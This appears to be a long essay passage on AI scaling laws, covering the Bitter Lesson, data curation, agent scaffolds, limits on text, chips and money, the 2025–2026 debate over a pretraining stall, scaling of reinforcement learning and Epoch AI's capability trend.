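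Her later essay, "On the Slow Death of Scaling", goes further. According to the blog post *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, it argues that scaling laws reliably predict only the pretraining loss, and that less reliable gains from compute make computer science "interesting again". In a 2026 Indian Express interview, *‘Making models bigger won’t get us far, AI must adapt like humans’*, she says that "scaling laws are broken now", though she still expects good returns from reinforcement learning and from using more compute to generate answers. She now runs Adaption Labs, a company built on this view.

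Her examples are sound, but they compare parameters rather than compute. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the 6ND rule, Llama therefore took about a fifth of Falcon's compute, although it has less than a twentieth of the parameters. A fivefold reduction is still impressive, but it fits the yearly gains in the table and can be explained without assuming that the scaling curves have broken. The leaderboard comparison is also lopsided, because it sets the best of many small models against every large one, including the bad ones.

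Small models often depend on large ones as well. Companies train small models on extra text and also on text written by a larger model, as Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* explains. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's ability with about 3 percent of the training compute, but the larger model had to be trained first.

Researchers at Anthropic, Stanford and elsewhere found a reason why choosing the training text can substitute for making a model larger, according to The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills that small ones miss*. They mixed two artificial tasks into the training text of models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. The small models learned a little from each rare example and then lost it while training on everything else, while large models retained it until the next example.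 Making a task more common in the text can therefore teach it to a smaller model, but someone must first decide that the task is worth teaching.

### Is chosen data built-in knowledge?

This decision is the kind of human contribution Brooks had in mind. Whether it counts against the Bitter Lesson depends on how people make that decision, because "data curation" covers very different kinds of work.

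Some of the human design is close to what Sutton recommends. Developers of recent web datasets train a classifier to predict which pages will improve a model, and keep those pages. A person chooses the goal, but the selection is learned from results and improves with more compute. Reinforcement learning with an automatic check is similar, since the model produces many attempts and training uses the ones that pass.

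Hand-written examples seem to be built-in human knowledge in every sense that matters to Sutton's argument, even though no one types that knowledge into the program. *The sample efficiency black hole*, an essay on Patel's site, describes companies hiring specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, and lawyers to write realistic securities filings. It estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write examples and marking guides and explain their reasoning. The cost rises with the number of skills and does not fall when computing gets cheaper, which is what Sutton disliked about hand-built systems.

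Ordinary web text falls in between. It is full of human knowledge, but its writers were not trying to teach a machine, and nobody had to anticipate which parts would be useful. Rogers asks why companies adjust their mixtures of text to suit particular benchmarks if models learn so generally. A fair answer is that models learn generally from the text they get, but people still have to choose that text.

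### Testing the lesson on papers and on agents

In 2024 Mojtaba Yousefi and Jack Collins had language models rate two decades of titles and abstracts from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, for how well they fitted Sutton's principles. The ratings showed a clear move towards general learning methods and heavier use of compute. This is good evidence that researchers changed their habits, but weaker evidence that they were right to, because authors also follow fashion and a rater can learn little from an abstract about how much design went into the work.

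AI agents provide a more direct test. An agent is a language model inside a program, called a scaffold or harness, that gives it tools, instructions and rules for when to retry. People write most scaffolds by hand to make up for the model's weaknesses. Sutton's lesson implies that this work should help less as models improve, and may eventually get in the way.

The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares scaffolds on the repair of real software bugs. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scaffolds fixed between 33.6 and 53.6 percent of the bugs. With the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was only 73.2 to 77.6 percent, and a deliberately minimal scaffold reached 76.8. Switching to a better model with the same scaffold added about 24 percentage points. The narrower range is what one would expect from the Bitter Lesson, though the survey lists fewer scaffolds for the newer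 models, and scores near the top of a test have less room to differ.

*Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) tests agents on scientific research tasks. With a weaker model, MiniMax-M2.7, all the scaffolds scored between 56.1 and 58.1 percent. With the much stronger Claude Opus 4.7, the scores spread out, and a minimal scaffold beat two elaborate ones, Hermes Agent (64.6 percent) and Claude Code (62.2 percent). The extra hand-built structure seems to have held the stronger model back.

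But scaffolds still matter a great deal. *Mingbird* (2026) cites an experiment with five models in which changing the scaffold moved a single model's score by up to 28 points on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, and another study in which the ranking of models reversed from one scaffold to the next. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) reports that GPT-4o solved 21.5 percent of a set of hard tasks with a scaffold made for them, against 6.7 percent with a general one. It also describes a model that spent 20 minutes and $9 on a computer game that didn't work. With a scaffold that used several agents, the model then spent 6 hours and $200 on a game that did work. The second scaffold let the model use far more compute, so we can't credit the success to design alone.

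*Harness Engineering* (2026) describes an experiment in which a system started with a bare scaffold and improved it automatically, using feedback from its own runs. Measured separately, the new tools raised the score by 3.3 points and long-term memory raised it by 5.6, while the rewritten instructions lowered it by 2.3. The improvement also carried over across four model families. Tools and memory are useful for almost any task, while instructions tend to contain advice about particular ones. The results are therefore a small example of the distinction Sutton needs between general methods and task-specific knowledge, made without labeling anything "general" after the fact.

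*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) warns that when an agent is given a detailed scaffold, a high score partly reflects the work of the person who wrote the scaffold. The agent only has to carry out a method, whereas with an open instruction it would have to discover one.

### The version that survives

This evidence contradicts Rogers' "hard" reading of the lesson, that scale is all you need. People invented the transformer, better training text may have contributed more than better models in recent years, and a good scaffold can still raise a score by 20 points. Brooks is right that people have kept working, but on different things.

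The "soft" reading holds up better, and the evidence makes it more specific. Designs that apply in many fields and gain value as compute grows, such as the transformer, have outlasted those that encode how to do one task. Engineers who write detailed instructions for today's model should expect to delete many of them for the next one. The soft reading is about where to put human effort, and it leaves people plenty to do.

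Expert-written data is the hardest case for Sutton's Bitter Lesson. If companies can replace most expert writing with automatic checks and text that models generate for themselves, language models will have followed the path from AlphaGo, which learned partly from human games, to AlphaGo Zero, which learned from self-play. If each new skill continues to need hundreds of specialists, the lesson may still be right, but it will count against language models, the systems people most often cite to support it.

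## How far can scaling continue?

To keep improving their models, companies need more and more text, chips, electricity, money and specialists' time. A scaling law can still hold after the next point on its curve has become too expensive for anyone to reach.

### Ord's paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord called scaling "poor but predictable" in his Forethought essay "The Scaling Paradox". Models have improved impressively from year to year, yet they improve very little for each extra unit of compute. The yearly improvement was large because companies increased their compute so quickly.

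Ord restates Kaplan and colleagues' law in terms of accuracy, defined as one divided by the loss. Loss falls as compute to the power −0.05, so the compute required rises as the twentieth power of accuracy. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the resources needed to solve it grow as a fixed power of its size, but they usually mean a power of three or less. Ord adds that the well-known graphs make it hard to see how bad this is. Their horizontal axes cover many orders of magnitude and their vertical axes about half of one, but the plotting software stretches both until the line runs from corner to corner, so readers can learn nothing from how steep it looks.

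The twentieth power overstates the compute needed, because it comes from a fit without a floor on the loss. Ord also thinks Hoffmann and colleagues' results make the problem worse, since their curve bends on logarithmic axes and so the compute needed grows faster than any fixed power. But a floor produces that bend even when the reducible loss follows a clean power law. If Liu and Gore's exponent of one sixth is right, compute must grow as the sixth power of the improvement in reducible loss. That is still terrible by the standards of computer science, so Ord's main point holds.

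In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, from February 2026, Ord extends the argument to every way of spending more compute on AI. The gains are steady but the inputs grow exponentially. That growth can't go on forever, so the gains are "naturally time-limited". He adds that the growth in inputs may be hiding basic faults in the learning algorithms.

Ord also gives the best reply, which is that revenue need not track technical measures such as loss and test scores. If a slightly better model is worth far more to customers, revenue can grow faster than cost even while each improvement takes many times the compute. Ord notes that this would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can. A company could then pay for each training run with the profits from the last, until it ran short of something money can't quickly buy, such as power or chips.

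Some early figures fit the reply. According to Epoch AI, the combined revenues of leading AI companies grew more than ninefold over 2023 and 2024, while the cost of a leading AI supercomputer doubled every 13 months, which is about a 3.6-fold increase over two years. But revenue grew from a small base, and these figures don't measure profit.

The cost of using the best models has both risen and fallen. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, running a set of benchmarks on it cost twice as much as on the company's previous best model, for a score 5.7 percent higher. Five months later its successor, Fable 5.2, launched at $8 per million input tokens instead of $10, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Epoch AI estimates that the cost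 of reaching a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level, so new abilities soon become much cheaper.

### Text

*Will we run out of data?*, by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, gives the best-known estimate of how much text is available for training. The 2024 revision puts the stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This excludes text too poor to train on and allows for training on good text more than once. The paper projected that the largest training sets would reach this size between 2026 and 2032. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens in 2020, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout was trained on about 40 trillion in 2025, including images.

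When the text runs out depends on how companies split their compute between model size and training data. At 20 tokens per parameter, training on the estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens would take about 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations. That is 54 times the compute of the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI also estimates that the compute of the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the stock would run out around the end of 2027, or in 2026 or 2029 using the low and high estimates of its size. A company that trains smaller models on more text, so that they need less compute to run, would run out sooner.

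Running out of text might affect the loss surprisingly little. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, limited data adds only about 0.01 to the loss at 300 trillion tokens, so unlimited text could lower it by no more than that. The formula was fitted to runs of at most 500 billion tokens, though, and extrapolating it to 600 times as many is risky. Loss is also an average, and a model short of data would mostly miss rare facts and skills that hardly affect an average.

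Companies can also repeat text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained about 400 models for *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), some of them on the same text many times over. They fitted a formula for how much fresh text the repeated passes are worth:

$$D' = U\left[1 + 15.4\left(1 - e^{-R/15.4}\right)\right]$$

U is the amount of unique text and R is the number of passes after the first.

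| Passes through the text | Worth of the training, in passes over fresh text |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 16.4 |

Four passes over a text are therefore nearly as good as one pass over four times as much text, and passes beyond a few dozen add almost nothing. Chen and colleagues' larger models began memorising within ten passes, but they were trained on only 100 million tokens. The number of useful passes probably depends on the model's size relative to the text. The limit of about 16 times the text is also evidence against the idea that more training steps can replace more text, at least at the sizes Muennighoff and colleagues tried.

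Companies can also have models write new training text. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly trained a small language model on text generated by its previous version. Each version was worse than the last, because a model's output under-represents rare things and the next model under-represents them further. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that the decline largely goes away if the original human text stays in the training data, and a sensible company would keep it there.

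Training on generated text helps most when something besides the model adds information. A proof checker adds information by rejecting wrong proofs, and a web page provides it when a model rewrites the page more clearly. If a model invents a town's history, the text adds no information about the town. Synthetic data can therefore greatly extend the supply of training data in mathematics and programming, but much less in subjects where facts have to be gathered through observation or research.

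### Chips and money

Growth in the supply of chips has slowed more visibly than growth in the supply of text. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing capacity of the AI chips added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. There are some signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI says they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

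If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year while the world's supply of AI chips grows 2.5-fold, the share of chips they use will double every year. A share of 3 percent would become 96 percent in five years, leaving almost no chips to serve customers. The largest runs can outgrow the supply for a while because companies can concentrate chips in fewer places. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year.

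If compute grew more slowly, loss would fall more slowly. Under the one-sixth law, a company that increases its compute fivefold a year cuts its reducible loss by about 24 percent a year. At 2.5-fold, the cut is about 14 percent. Better methods would add to these gains. By the estimates in the previous section, they have had the same effect as multiplying compute by between 1.6 and 2.8 each year.

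Money may run short before chips do. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. A company past that point has to borrow, sell shares or spend its savings. It can do so for years if lenders believe in the returns, but whether it keeps spending then depends partly on people outside the company.

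Epoch AI is more hopeful in a report commissioned by Google DeepMind. It extrapolated the trends in compute, power and data to 2030, looked for bottlenecks, and judged each of them "likely to be surmountable". That judgement covers what is physically and financially possible. Whether companies will choose to pay depends on how valuable the models are, which the curves can't predict.

### Did pretraining stall?

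In 2025, many people came to believe that pretraining had already reached its limit. Ilya Sutskever had contributed to this view in December 2024, when he compared data to fossil fuel and told the field's largest conference that pretraining as people knew it would end because there is only one internet.

On 27 February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it called its largest model so far. Altman warned that it would not do especially well on benchmarks. OpenAI charged developers 30 times as much for its input as for GPT-4o's, and stopped offering it to them within five months. Epoch AI gave GPT-4.5 a score of 137.6 on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. That was a record for a model without reasoning training, and two points above the trend for such models. But OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, had scored 142.7 ten weeks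 earlier. The extra scale had therefore improved performance about as much as before, though customers already had a better option in o1.

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, credited improvements in both pretraining and later training, and wrote that there were "no walls in sight". Google published neither the model's loss nor its compute, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the improvement in pretraining came from scale or from a better recipe. The model's score of 153.1 on the index was another record, and was about a point below the trend line that Epoch AI later fitted to reasoning models.

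A week later Sutskever told Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research, "just with big computers". He doubted that scaling up another hundredfold would transform everything. Neither he nor Vinyals offered a measurement. Sutskever runs a company that is betting on new ideas, and Google sells the models that Vinyals praised.

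The first measurements came a year later, in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. All were measured on the same set of OpenAI's own code, which the models had not seen. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model, which means that the typical probability of the right token rose from 37 to 40 and then to 47 percent.

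The improvement was very uneven. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. The larger GPT-4.5 was the exception, with a loss close to that of GPT-5.5, released 14 months later.

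Both sides of the dispute were partly right. OpenAI's pretraining barely advanced for most of three years, while the company's models improved through reinforcement learning. But the one much larger model of that period had a lower loss, as a scaling law predicts. The figures suggest that OpenAI had mostly stopped making its models bigger, and they provide no evidence that greater scale would not have helped.

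Raschka (2026) also reads the data this way in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, but would like to see the losses plotted against training compute instead of dates. OpenAI hasn't published the compute figures, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from using more compute and how much from reaching a lower loss with the same compute. OpenAI attributes the recent acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to AI doing some of the work.

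The measurements have other weaknesses. Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact, and according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI admits that the test set is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. The new vocabulary is about twice as large, so the same text splits into fewer tokens, each harder to predict on average. If a text took 10 percent fewer tokens, an equally good model's loss per token would rise from 0.91 to 1.01. An uncorrected change of that size would have hidden real progress between 2023 and 2025. It wouldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

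OpenAI believes that losses below 0.8 brought new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and expects more between 0.70 and 0.68. At the recent pace, getting there from 0.76 would take about five or six months. Pachocki says he doesn't know what the new abilities will be, and that nobody could have predicted which loss would bring which ability. He proposes that companies agree not to go below certain losses until they can monitor models better.

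He also writes that loss will fall more slowly as it nears its floor, but that smaller gains will then mean larger leaps in intelligence. This may be true, but it also makes the scaling hypothesis harder to refute, since both a fast and a slow fall in loss would count as progress.

### Reinforcement learning

While pretraining stalled, companies found a new use for compute in reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) looked for a scaling law for this kind of training. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of compute on Nvidia's GB200 chips, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, and tested it on 1,000 similar held-out problems.

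A power law fitted their results poorly. They got more stable fits from an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{mid}/C)^{B}}$$

R₀ is the share of attempts that succeed before this training, and R_C is the share after compute C. A is the ceiling the share approaches, C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. In one comparison, the team's best recipe had a B of about 2, which is the value used in the table.

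| Compute, as a multiple of C_mid | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 4 | 94% |
| 10 | 99% |

Under the one-sixth law, each tenfold increase in pretraining compute removes about a third of the remaining reducible loss, however many increases came before. By contrast, reinforcement learning on fixed problems has achieved nearly all its possible gain once compute reaches ten times C_mid.

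The ceiling, A, depends on the training recipe. Storing the model's final scores with more numerical precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of the recipe, and a different loss function also raised it. Allowing answers of up to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, as did larger batches. Some methods that did better with little compute did worse with a lot of it, which Khatri and colleagues call a reason for "embracing the Bitter Lesson".

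The ceiling also depends on pretraining. Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model, passed the small model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. If that holds generally, reinforcement learning will still depend on continued pretraining, because it achieves more when it starts from a better model.

These curves are smooth for a stable recipe, but their forecasts have been tested over a much shorter range than those for pretraining. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of one run and closely forecast the next 50,000. That extrapolates by a factor of two, whereas OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss extrapolated by a factor of 10,000 or more. Khatri and colleagues left out the first 1,500 hours because including them made the fits unstable, and some of the other recipes they tried became unstable as training went on. Three identical runs gave ceilings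 that differed by about 0.02 in either direction. The curve also forecasts success on problems like those in training, and that success may not carry over to other work.

Nobody has yet published a law that covers model size, pretraining compute and reinforcement learning together, which Khatri and colleagues list as the next step. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) addresses the narrower question of how best to allocate the compute used to generate attempts.

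Ord is pessimistic about how much compute reinforcement learning needs. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing its accuracy on a hard school mathematics competition. One chart plots accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute used for answering. In both, accuracy rises along a straight line as compute grows by equal factors, but the line for reinforcement learning is about half as steep. This suggests that a gain that takes 100 times the compute when answering takes 10,000 times the compute in reinforcement learning. The estimate is rough because the charts have no numbers on their compute axes and cover only one competition.

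At first, labs could scale up reinforcement learning with little effect on total training compute because they started with so little of it. DeepSeek used only 3.75 percent as much compute for reinforcement learning on R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, as for pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. A tenfold increase from there would have raised total training compute by only about a third, but a second tenfold increase would multiply the total by about three and a half. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and xAI did much the same between Grok 3 and Grok 4. By the end of 2025, further tenfold increases would therefore probably have required much more total compute.

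### Paying for each answer

A company pays for training compute once, but for inference compute every time someone uses the model. Heavy spending on inference therefore suits rare and valuable questions. Few people would spend $1,000 on an answer about a recipe, but a company might spend far more to find a new proof or the cause of a software failure.

Returns to the compute used for answering also look logarithmic. Forethought observes that each equal gain in o1's accuracy requires multiplying that compute, as one would expect from trying possibilities one after another. Accuracy also can't pass 100 percent, so the trend on any one test has to end. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord says that a preview version of o3 wrote as much text as the Encyclopaedia Britannica to solve a puzzle that his ten-year-old can do and that someone online would solve for less than $5.

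That example is out of date because the price of a given ability drops so fast. The logarithmic pattern is harder to avoid, except in work that a program can check, such as the proofs discussed in the section on reliability.

### The capability trend

Pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference compute have produced a steady rise in measured ability. Epoch AI scales its ability index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The trend for models without reasoning training had been about 6 points a year.

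Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of the 11th. The trend line gave about 168 for that week, with a 90 percent interval of 164 to 174, so the new model was about five months ahead of the trend and at the top of the interval. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched that score within days.

Progress may be speeding up. METR studied Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, and estimated that their abilities are advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration.

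None of this is a scaling law, because the trend is plotted against time. Like Moore's law, it describes what an industry achieved while it was spending more money, hiring more people and changing its methods, so it can't be used to predict progress in a year when companies stopped doing those things.

The compute of the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year both before and after September 2024, but the index rose faster afterward. If compute alone set the score, each tenfold increase would have added about 9 points before that date and 20 points after it. One law can't have both slopes, so something else changed, and the obvious candidate is reinforcement learning.

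The size of the change also depends on where the analyst puts the break. In an earlier fit with the break in April 2024, Epoch AI found gains of about 8 points a year before the break and 15 after. The straight line depends on the choice of units, since another scale that ranked every model in the same order could turn it into a curve. Someone planning for next year can reasonably extend the line if they expect companies to keep increasing everything that has sustained it.
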